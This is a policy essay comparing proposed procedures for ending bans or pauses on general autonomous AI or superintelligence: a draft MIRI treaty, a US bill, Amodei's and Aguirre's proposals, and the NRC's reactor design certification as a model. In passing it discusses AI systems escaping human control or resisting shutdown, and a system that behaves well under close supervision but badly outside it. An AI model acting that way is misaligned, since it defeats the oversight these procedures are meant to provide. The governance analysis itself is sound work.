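# Who could certify that a ban on general autonomous AI may end, and by what procedure

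## What it means to certify that a ban on general autonomous AI may end

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would ban general autonomous AI and leave the rest of the industry free to work. General autonomous AI is broad in scope, acts on its own over long tasks, and matches or exceeds skilled humans. Some proponents want the ban to be permanent, while others would reopen the question once stated conditions hold. Somebody would then have to determine that the conditions hold, and somebody would have to change the law. Certification is the formal determination that the conditions hold, and the certifier is the body that makes it.

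### What the ban would cover

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies), argues for such a ban in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He objects that the usual definition of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as human-level AI doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He instead defines it by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at levels that match or exceed top human capability, and he would prohibit this combination.

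He calls everything short of the combination tool AI, meaning systems that are limited in autonomy, generality or capability and remain under human direction. His examples in *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the essay, include an auction-bidding bot (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general, but neither autonomous nor very capable) and AlphaGo (superhuman, but only at Go). Systems with two of the three properties would stay legal, but he thinks managing them would take major effort. If a tool has some autonomy, he wants a guarantee that limits its scope of action, and he defines a guarantee as a probability and a reason to believe it.

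Proposals differ on which systems a ban should cover. The main American bill would ban "artificial superintelligence", which the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition does not mention autonomy. The bill could therefore ban a very capable system that only answers questions, which Aguirre, who speaks well of "passive oracles", would count as a tool. So a certifier might have to settle whether a system falls under the ban before asking whether the ban should still apply.

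### Finding and authorisation

Exit criteria are the conditions that must hold before the ban may end, and someone has to judge whether they have been met. Suppose a criterion requires the chance of operators losing the ability to shut a system down to stay below one in a million per year. Someone has to choose the tests, judge whether the results support so low a figure, and check that the system tested is the one the developer intends to run. Two honest bodies could reach different conclusions from the same criterion and data.

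Aguirre says a lot about the criteria for ending a ban but very little about the procedure. He would allow humanity to go further only once it has the scientific understanding and governance capacity to do so safely, and he calls this a "momentous and irreversible" choice that humanity as a whole should make. His closing chapter, *The choice before us*, sets strong safety guarantees and a meaningful global dialogue as conditions. He names no body that would judge whether the guarantees are strong enough or whether the dialogue has happened.

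His two conditions do usefully separate two kinds of decision. On safety guarantees, the certifier must make a *finding*, a conclusion on the facts. The global dialogue is supposed to produce an *authorisation*, the legal act that ends or loosens the ban. Whether people can control a given system is at least partly a scientific question, but whether they should build it is not. That second question would remain open even if control were perfect, because a perfectly obedient system could still put most people out of work or give its owner enormous power. OpenAI, a leading developer, has published a similar distinction. In its post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026),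 they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, while Altman leaves it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI may become.

The division between certifying and authorising blurs when a certifier reports that a system is "safe enough", because "enough" is a value judgement. One remedy is for the authorising body to set the tolerable level of risk beforehand, so that the certifier reports only whether the system meets it. This works best in fields with a record of failures, where, as Aguirre notes, engineers publish figures such as the mean time between failures. Nobody has a comparable record for general autonomous AI. Aguirre has some hope for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a given property, but he concedes that it currently works only for quite short programs and simple properties.

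In most designs, a positive finding from the certifier would be necessary for authorisation but not sufficient, because the legislature could still refuse. If the legislature can also proceed after a negative finding, the finding is only advice.

### The procedure from application to reimposition

Suppose a statute bans general autonomous AI and lets developers apply for an exemption. The process begins with an application, which defines what the certifier must decide. The applicant might be a company with one model, a government that wants to end the whole ban, or the certifier acting on its own initiative. The application's wording matters because a finding about one version of a model with one set of tools may be weak evidence about the same model after six months of further training.

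Next, the applicant submits its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The certifier also runs its own tests if it has the staff and the access. In the challenge stage that follows, other people try to find flaws in the safety case. This stage is easy to leave out, and it is expensive to do well because the developer holds the model, most of the data and much of the relevant expertise. If no critic has money and access, the certifier gets only the developer's side of the argument.

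The certifier then writes its finding, ideally with reasons, its degree of confidence and any dissents. Its members will usually vote on the finding, and the authorising body will then vote on what to do about it, perhaps under a different majority rule. Authorisation takes whatever legal form the ban requires, such as a statute, a licence or a decision of treaty parties, and can carry conditions.

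Whoever loses may want to appeal, and the timing can matter more than the grounds. If the authorisation takes effect while the appeal is pending, the developer may have finished training the system before a court rules. After that, somebody has to monitor whether the conditions still hold, and somebody needs the legal power to reimpose the ban. Reimposing it also requires that people can still switch the system off and account for every copy. Aguirre observes that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), users can generally remove its safety measures, and no later order from a regulator can recall the copies.

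### Two ways to be wrong

False lifting means ending the ban when the exit criteria do not in fact hold. False retention means keeping it when they do.

Aguirre argues that lifting the ban too early is more to be feared than keeping it too long, because the harm may be irreversible. If humanity waits, it can still build the technology once it knows how to do so safely, and "almost everyone" will still enjoy the benefits. It may lose everything if it rushes, with no second attempt. Reimposing the ban would not stop a system that its operators cannot shut down.

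The word "almost" matters because Aguirre accepts that cures will take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that argues for slowing down. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Such losses add up with each year of delay, and lifting the ban later would prevent further losses but not undo earlier ones.

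Delay may also weaken the ban itself. As chips and training methods improve, more people become able to build what the ban forbids. Amodei warns that not building the technology may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. False retention could then lead to the same outcome as false lifting, a dangerous system in the world, but with a less careful builder. Aguirre thinks the ban can hold while everyone waits, because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware and governments can verify compliance through them. In that case, false retention does harm but can be corrected. His asymmetry between the two errors depends on this, because if he is wrong, both may be permanent and the case for waiting is much weaker.

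False lifting is also easier to notice than false retention. It tends to become apparent, at worst through a catastrophe, while false retention leaves hardly any trace because nobody builds the system that would have proved harmless. A public certifier that expects blame only for visible mistakes will therefore lean towards keeping the ban, and a company that loses money with every week of delay will lean towards lifting it.

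Lifting the ban in stages, each of which can be reviewed or reversed before the next begins, reduces the stakes of any single finding. This helps only with dangers that appear at a small scale before they appear at a large one. A system that behaves well under close supervision but badly outside it would pass the early stages.

### Five ways a ban can end

General repeal removes the prohibition for everyone, so nobody needs permission afterwards. A mistaken finding does the most damage here because later systems are no longer checked case by case. Where a law describes its ban as permanent, as the American superintelligence bill does, repeal is the obvious lawful way to end it.

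A licence exempts one system and leaves the ban in force for the rest. The certifier can then examine a particular model, its use and its safeguards, which is much easier than declaring a whole class of technology safe. The same American bill would take this route for systems below superintelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a temporary pause followed by federal approval before deployment. Licensing has limits for the most capable systems. If a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible harm, one wrong licence is as bad as a wrong repeal. Every licence also gives the holder's competitors a reason to demand their own.

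Raising a compute threshold loosens a ban without anyone examining a system. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model before a prohibition or supervision applies. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House version of the American bill sets the threshold for its temporary pause at 10²⁵ operations and has the head of a new department adjust it every year. Raising it to 10²⁶ would release every model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. An annual adjustment looks routine and may attract little scrutiny, but it could change what companies may build as much as a repeal would. A fixed threshold also becomes looser over time, because better training methods let developers build more capable systems with the same amount of compute. According to the Spanish-language Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de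 frontera*, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps and would have a qualified agency set them. Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, but the agency would have to measure capability, which is harder than counting operations.

A ban can also expire on a set date. Legislators then guess how long the problem will take to solve, and the date replaces the exit criteria. They can renew the ban, but those who want to keep it must assemble a majority.

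Lastly, a ban can end through withdrawal or collapse, without anyone making a finding or authorising the end. A state leaves the treaty, a government stops enforcing the law, or evasion spreads until compliance looks foolish, even though the text may be unchanged. The other routes should be designed with this risk in mind, because states and companies have a reason to go around a certification procedure so demanding that no one expects it ever to allow the ban to end.

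### When nobody decides

Any of these procedures can fail to produce a decision, and a default rule then determines whether the ban continues or lapses. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI, so the halt would continue if Congress did nothing. Amodei, as Diario TI reports, proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. An agency could extend this period, which would otherwise end automatically.

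Whether a ban continues or lapses by default can matter more than the criteria for ending it. For example, five states might share authority over a ban, each with a veto. If the ban continues until all five agree to lift it, any one of them can keep it in place indefinitely. If a treaty with the same exit criteria instead lets the ban lapse unless all five agree to renew it, any one of them can end it.

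Defaults also affect how people behave before any vote. Those who prefer the default outcome need only delay, which they can easily do by withholding evidence, litigating, or leaving seats on the certifying body empty. The pause in the American bill would last until the new department had its full staff and had issued its rules. An administration could therefore prolong the pause by hiring slowly, or end it sooner by quickly hiring people who would write lenient rules.

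The burden of proof determines the outcome when the body does decide but the evidence is inconclusive. An unclear record keeps the ban in place if the applicant carries the burden and ends it if objectors do. Aguirre would place the burden on developers, who would have to supply extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before building the most capable systems. Evidence about machines that nobody has yet run at full scale will often be thin, so the burden may settle more cases than the wording of the criteria does. The burden and the default, which applies when no one acts, can also lead to opposite outcomes. For example, a law might require developers to prove safety to win an early exemption but let the whole ban lapse after five years if no one acts. A developer with a weak case would then do best to wait.

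### Where things stand in December 2026

No ban on general autonomous AI is in force. In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act went to committee in both the House (H.R. 10538) and the Senate (S. 5493). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls the shape of any AI legislation unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), writes that bans on superintelligence have some support in both parties, but it expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The Standard notes that President Trump's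 Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before developers release new models.

Developers imposed the existing pauses on themselves. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it decides in January that its work on safety and security has not advanced far enough. Each company chose its own criteria and decides for itself when to resume. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

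## Exit procedures in published proposals for bans and pauses

Under a legal ban, companies would no longer decide for themselves whether to resume. The published proposals differ on who should decide instead, and some do not name anyone.

### Conditions with no judge

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, has one of the shortest exit clauses. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reproduces it in full. The signatories want a prohibition that is "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

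The words "not lifted before" make the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. A government could keep the ban after both were met without contradicting the statement. The ban also stays in place if nobody decides whether the conditions are met.

The first condition requires scientists to predict how a project will be carried out. Even with an agreed way to measure consensus, a survey could find that scientists agree a safe method exists but not that development "will be done safely", because they doubt that a particular company, with rivals close behind, would follow the method.

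The signatories also differ on who has to be satisfied. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says scientists must determine how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, says nobody should release the technology until "developers and their funders know" that it cannot escape human control, which would leave the judgement with the companies. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says the proposal only requires adequate safety measures and isn't a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, so on his reading the exit looks more like granting a licence than repealing a ban.

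For the second condition, the institute published an American poll alongside the statement. In it, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. The poll covers one country and was released by an organisation that campaigns for the ban. A certifier couldn't use it to determine how much support for *lifting* the ban would count as strong, or whose support matters. Requiring the support of 60% of Americans would give the rest of the world no say, while requiring a majority in every country would let a single hesitant public keep the ban in place for everyone.

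Aguirre's essay has the same gap, since it names no judge for its safety guarantees or its global dialogue. Leaving this open is defensible in a short public statement, though not in a treaty or statute. The statement's signatories include Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a coalition that broad might have broken up over the design of an institution.

### A draft treaty run by the United States and China

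*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written by technical governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. The researchers expect that the halt may have to last for decades.

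Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body does the expert work, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years. The Council takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and a proposal fails without it, so either government alone can keep the ban in place. The Council may admit further members, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues prefer to limit the number of parties whose agreement is needed, because this keeps the treaty flexible. It also means that anyone pressing to loosen the ban has fewer governments to persuade.

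The technical body can change technical definitions and thresholds itself, but any single Council member can veto the change. Even with two members, this differs from a consensus rule, because a member that says nothing lets the change through instead of blocking it. Article III sets no deadline for a veto and doesn't require the Council to debate a change first. A government distracted by an election or a war could let through a higher threshold that it would not have voted for.

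Negotiators could dispute whether the technical body can change the thresholds without the Council's approval. Article III refers to the body "proposing" changes, which could imply that the Council must approve them, but under Article IV it "may modify" the thresholds. Scher and colleagues describe the draft as resilient to short-term pressure to relax thresholds because the Council must reach consensus. That is true of amendments to the treaty, but whether it is true of the thresholds depends on which article prevails.

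Under Article XIII, which covers fact-finding, the technical body may use methods of its choice to test models that developers trained within the limits, and the results inform any revision of the thresholds. The tests are meant to detect progress made despite the ban, such as a new way of prompting an old model that makes it much more capable. They would be useful for deciding when to tighten the limits but much less useful for deciding whether to lift the ban, because a model trained with 10²³ operations is weak evidence about one trained with 10²⁷. Article XIII does not require anyone to find that superintelligence has become safe to build.

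Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, but in the paper's discussion rather than the treaty text. The conditions "may include" a field of alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) that has solved problems successfully for years, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues say the details remain open to debate. The closest wording in the treaty is in the preamble, which affirms the need to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions".

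The Council could therefore end the ban without meeting any of these conditions. Under Article XIV, it sends all parties the proposed amendment with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once the Council reaches consensus. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council "is not obligated to adopt". They may also attend a review conference every three years. A party that objects to the Council's decision can complain to the Council or withdraw.

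Two governments could thus end the ban, and everyone else would share the danger without having a vote. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers. That is a good reason to give each of them a veto over lifting the ban, but it doesn't explain why their agreement should be enough to lift it.

### Carve-outs as a second exit

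Article IV allows exceptions without an amendment. The technical body may authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities that the Director-General deems safe. A carveout can permit training above 10²⁴ operations, with no upper limit. Article IV also sets no standard for "safe" and requires neither a safety case nor a published reason.

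A developer that wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, could seek an amendment or a carve-out. An amendment needs the approval of both governments. A carve-out needs the Director-General's approval, and either government can block it.

A carve-out could not lawfully cover superintelligence, which Article I still prohibits and the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But the draft limits compute because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. A carve-out removes that safety margin and relies on the Director-General to know at what point a system becomes superintelligent. It also removes Article II's presumption that training above the limits aims at superintelligence, which applies only if the technical body has not authorised the training.

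The more practical check is that American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval, at the training facility, before any run above 10²² operations starts. As worded, this applies to carve-outs too, so either government could still stop an individual run after failing to veto the carve-out that allowed it. But the inspectors would be deciding under time pressure about an activity that the Director-General had already called safe.

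Some carve-outs are hard to avoid because a compute limit alone can't distinguish tool AI, such as medical systems and self-driving cars, from the systems the treaty is meant to stop. Negotiators could keep carve-outs for narrow systems and require Council consensus for anything general. The rule on violations has a similar but smaller gap. A party that discovers a run above the limits must halt it, but the run may resume if the technical body approves.

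### Could the emergency power loosen the ban?

When "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval.

The most obvious use of this power is to tighten the thresholds. If someone discovered a training method that made small models dangerous, the Director-General could lower them the same day. But the article does not say which way a change must go, and a security risk can also be an argument for loosening them. For example, intelligence agencies might find a secret project in a country outside the treaty, and officials might conclude that they needed a more powerful model to defend against it. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the danger of a covert project against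 the danger of building superintelligence themselves.

Thirty days would be enough to train a model above the limit. The draft measures computing capacity in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second. A data centre with 100,000 such chips, running at half that speed, performs about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit, in less than two and a half days. The model would still exist after the old limit returned at the end of the month.

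A Director-General acting alone probably couldn't use the emergency power to loosen the restrictions, because each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions and the inspectors would still have to sign. The two governments could loosen the restrictions openly by consensus. The more likely danger is that, if frightened, they would use the emergency power instead, to avoid circulating a text and stating their rationale. Adding a sentence that allows emergency changes only if they make the restrictions stricter would remove this problem.

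### Other international proposals

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while states build international institutions to oversee AI. A fixed period works well as a planning target, but its end doesn't show whether the problem has been solved. An earlier treaty proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023) bans AI development above an agreed compute cap, so anyone with the authority to raise the cap can loosen the ban.

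The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would allow development by default. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The same institutes would then presumably both judge whether the risks had become acceptable and authorise development to resume. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, would have states agree on general commitments first and add detailed protocols later. Any exit procedure would then depend on those later negotiations, when states may know more about the technology and also have more money invested in it.

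### The American bill: two bans, two endings

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill's pause on advanced AI and its permanent ban on superintelligence would end in different ways.

According to Sanders and Casar, the pause ends once the new department is "up and running" with clear rules and model review processes. These conditions concern the department, which could meet them all before anyone had shown that a single model was safe. Safety is assessed only afterwards, when developers apply for federal approval.

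There is a good argument for this order, because only a competent body can make a sound finding. But if developers need approval only to deploy, they could train much larger models as soon as the rules exist and the pause ends. Training alone may be dangerous if a system can act inside the company that builds it. The sponsors' summary says the review processes should ensure safe development as well as deployment, so the department could require approval before training.

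In a press release published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders says that the country's most knowledgeable scientists would develop the safety rules. The sponsors' summary, however, describes a board of experts that gives the department independent advice. If the board can only advise, the department could end the pause over the board's objection.

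The superintelligence ban has no exit procedure, so Congress would have to pass a new statute to end it. It could do so through its ordinary procedure without any finding on safety, and it could also ignore a favourable finding indefinitely. The ban is "permanent" in that it stays in force by default, but a later Congress could still repeal it.

The department could also narrow the ban by interpreting the definition of superintelligence narrowly. Because it would enforce the ban, it would in practice decide which systems count as superintelligence and which are advanced systems that it may approve. The sponsors' descriptions differ enough to allow this. Their summary includes AI that matches human performance, while the press release covers AI that exceeds it across most domains. A system that equalled skilled people at many tasks and surpassed them at a few would be illegal under the summary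 but could be approved under the press release.

The summary closes one loophole by defining superintelligence to include systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. A developer therefore couldn't disable some of a superintelligence's abilities and then apply for approval. The department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but for other frontier systems it would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

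Neither chamber has passed the bill, which lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders intends to reintroduce it, and the new version could have a different exit clause.

### Blocking models one at a time

In his legislative outline of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei rejects a general ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He worries about authoritarian states, and he also argues that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

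Dario Amodei wants the government to decide on particular models. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists five elements of his plan: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent auditors with employee-like access, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Under the last element, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could block a model's training or deployment when its capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to the plan, describes the blocking power as "subject to a defined administrative process".

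A block of this kind can end when the developer improves its safeguards and the authority reassesses the same model. The evidence concerns a system that exists or that somebody has specified in detail. The authority also gains practice with every application, unlike a body that decides once in thirty years whether to end a global ban.

Amodei proposes a waiting period before a model helps build its successors, which would end without any such review. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps the automation loop from accelerating out of control. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days and exempts safety work. If an agency were slow to act, the period would still run out, unlike the pause in the American bill, which a slow department would prolong.

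The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that an earlier version of the plan, Anthropic's framework of June 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company below both financial limits could train a very large model without being covered. Anthropic would review the criteria at least once a year, so the scope of the rules could change, which is the same problem that the annual adjustment in the American bill raises.

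The burden of proof also needs settling. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) quotes Amodei's June position that releases should be "blocked or reversed" if models fail to meet high standards of safety. An inconclusive test would stop a model under that wording, but might not under Hot Air's description of the November power as one to block models for "unacceptable risk".

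Amodei and the MIRI researchers disagree mainly about when anyone can detect the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so governments must stop development before somebody trains a dangerous system. Amodei would require risk assessments before training as well as before release. This works if the assessors can estimate what a planned model will be able to do. If they can't, they will approve some training runs they would have blocked had they known the result, and the plan will lean towards false lifting. The MIRI draft, by contrast, could keep the ban long after the danger had passed, because ending it depends on two rival governments agreeing, with no binding criteria for when they should.

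Casar responded to Amodei's outline by saying that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. His objection applies at least as strongly to MIRI's Director-General, who can call an activity safe without giving reasons. Amodei does keep one check on a mistaken regulator, since InfoCom reports that companies would remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. Official clearance would therefore not protect them in court. This liability helps with ordinary accidents but would not help after a disaster that left nobody able to sue.

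OpenAI's proposal, with its test of safeguards at each capability threshold, follows a similar sequence.

### The procedures compared

The table shows what each proposal specifies about ending its ban or pause. The draft treaty and the American bill each have two rows because each has two exit procedures.

| Proposal and route | Who finds the facts | Who authorises | Voting rule | Appeal | Role of the public | If nobody acts |
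|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists, by "broad consensus"; no body named | Not named | Not specified | Not specified | "Strong buy-in", with no measure given | Ban stays |
| Aguirre's essay | Not named | Humanity as a whole, by no named procedure | Not specified | Not specified | Joins a global dialogue | Ban stays |
| MIRI draft, amendment | Technical body tests models within the limits | Executive Council | Consensus of the United States and China | Complaint to the same Council | None | Ban stays |
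| MIRI draft, carve-out | Director-General | Technical body | Passes unless a Council member vetoes it | Complaint to the same Council | None | Ban stays; an approved carve-out stands |
| American bill, pause | No safety finding required | New department, by opening and issuing rules | Not specified | Not specified | Through elections | Pause continues |
| American bill, superintelligence ban | No finding required | Congress, by a new statute | Ordinary legislation | Not specified | Through elections | Ban stays |
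| Amodei's outline, blocking of one model | Agencies or licensed testers | Government | Not specified | "Defined administrative process" | Not specified | Model may proceed |

None of the proposals for a general ban names a body to decide whether the ban can safely end. The MIRI draft includes a technical body that could do this, but that body's present task is to watch for progress below the limits. The American bill would create a department that could also do it, but the department could approve only systems outside the superintelligence ban.

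A national ban and a treaty could also be in force together, since the bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Freeing American companies from the limits would then require both repeal by Congress and a vote of the Executive Council. This would make wrongly lifting the limits less likely and wrongly keeping them more likely. But if the treaty's technical body exempted a project and neither government vetoed it, a Chinese developer could start training while American law still restricted its American competitors. Congress would then have to decide on repeal with a rival already ahead.

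## A national regulator that approves designs: the nuclear reactor model

The department in the American bill would have to examine AI systems before approving them, but the sponsors have not described how. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, has a detailed procedure for examining designs. Federal law forbids anyone to build or run a reactor without a licence, so every American nuclear plant operates under an exemption from a standing ban.

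### From application to certified design

A company that wants to sell the same reactor to several customers can ask the NRC to certify the design under Part 52 of the agency's regulations. The regulations require a standard design to be detailed enough to use at many sites "without reopening or repeating the review" (eCFR).

The application includes a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the limits on its operation and its behaviour in accidents. It also includes the results of a probabilistic risk assessment. In this assessment, engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and trace what follows if each safety system works or fails. They estimate how likely each sequence of events is and add up the estimates for those that damage the core, which gives an expected frequency of core damage per year of operation.

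NRC engineers check this work, send the applicant written questions, run their own calculations and watch some of the tests. The applicant often revises the design or the application in response. The staff then publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation report, which is the main finding on the facts.

The application also goes to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957. Under § 52.53 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the committee must report on the parts that concern safety, and it sends its conclusions to the Commission in a public letter. The Commission does not have to follow the advice, but the public can see when it rejects it.

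The NRC certifies a design by issuing a regulation. It publishes a proposed rule for public comment, and the commissioners vote on the final version. When a utility later applies for a licence to use the design, opponents cannot reargue the issues the NRC has resolved, so the utility does not have to defend them again. The NRC can impose changes only on limited grounds, such as a need to protect public health and safety. Lawyers call this protection finality. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2019), which advocates for advanced reactors, describes a weaker alternative called a standard design approval, which records the staff's conclusions but lets later proceedings reconsider them.

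### From certified design to running plant

Even with a certified design, a utility must apply for a licence to build and operate a reactor at a particular site. The NRC then examines local hazards, such as floods and earthquakes, and anything the certification left open. Some states also have moratoria on new plants.

The licence lists inspections and tests and the result each must produce. The operator may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the finished plant meets these criteria. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the NRC made this finding for Unit 3 in August 2022, ten years after issuing the licence and sixteen years after first certifying the design. The NRC therefore decides separately whether the design is sound, whether a company may build it at a given place, and whether the company built the plant as approved.

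### NuScale's first design

On 31 December 2016, NuScale Power, an Oregon company, applied for certification of a small reactor design. The NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) describes up to twelve 50-megawatt modules in a shared pool of water. In an accident, natural circulation would cool them without pumps or emergency diesel generators.

The NRC accepted NuScale's application for review in March 2017, and its staff issued their final safety evaluation on 28 August 2020, according to SNEPC's *NRC Moves to Issue Final Design Certification for NuScale Nuclear Module*. The proposed rule followed in July 2021, with 105 days for public comment. The commissioners voted unanimously for certification in July 2022, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Final rule certifying NuScale SMR design published*, and the rule took effect on 21 February 2023. The technical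 review took about 41 months, and the legal steps took another 30. The legal steps had also been long for one of the first certified designs, General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which was certified in May 1997, almost three years after NRC staff finished their report in July 1994. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million on its application.

Many of the NRC's requirements were written for large conventional plants, and the agency granted NuScale 17 exemptions from them. One concerned the control rods that stop the chain reaction. NuScale's analysis showed that if one rod stuck, the reaction could restart after a shutdown in some conditions, which the general design criteria did not allow. The company argued that power would stay below 10% and that the passive cooling system could remove the heat. The NRC independently verified the results and granted the exemption because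 the design still met the requirement's purpose.

A dispute over NuScale's emergency cooling valves shows how the authorising body can influence the finding. The valves had a blocking device to stop them from opening while the reactor was at high pressure, because opening too early could damage the fuel. Nuclear engineers usually assume that any single active component might fail, but NuScale did not assume this for the device's closing function. In July 2019 the NRC's commissioners, who would later vote on the design, directed the staff to review the accident analysis without that assumption, which meant leaving out one way the design could fail. The commissioners considered this consistent with the agency's risk goals, and they may well have been right. A statute for AI should state whether the authorising body may give such instructions and require it to publish any it gives, as the NRC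 did.

The ACRS raised two more problems in letters in 2020. The first concerned boron, which reactor operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. When the water boils and condenses elsewhere, the boron stays behind, so the condensed water could flow back into the core with too little boron. NuScale changed the design, and the NRC lists boron redistribution among the issues it resolved.

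The second problem was that water could surge back and forth inside the steam generator tubes. NuScale first wrote that devices at the tube inlets would *preclude* these oscillations. A later revision said the devices would reduce them "to acceptable limits", and another after that said they would reduce the *potential* for them. The staff had relied on the earlier statements and noticed the gaps only after issuing an advance version of their safety evaluation. NuScale had tested the devices only with water flowing forwards. If the devices broke, they could damage several tubes and interfere with emergency cooling.

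The NRC concluded that NuScale had not demonstrated compliance on this point, but certified the design anyway. The certification did not treat three issues as settled: the steam generator, radiation shielding around pipe openings, and possible leaks from a gas-monitoring system. The first company to apply for a licence would have to resolve all three. The NRC argued that each issue was narrow and did not affect the rest of the review. This is a reasonable way to avoid holding up a whole design, provided nobody can operate the reactor before the later review.

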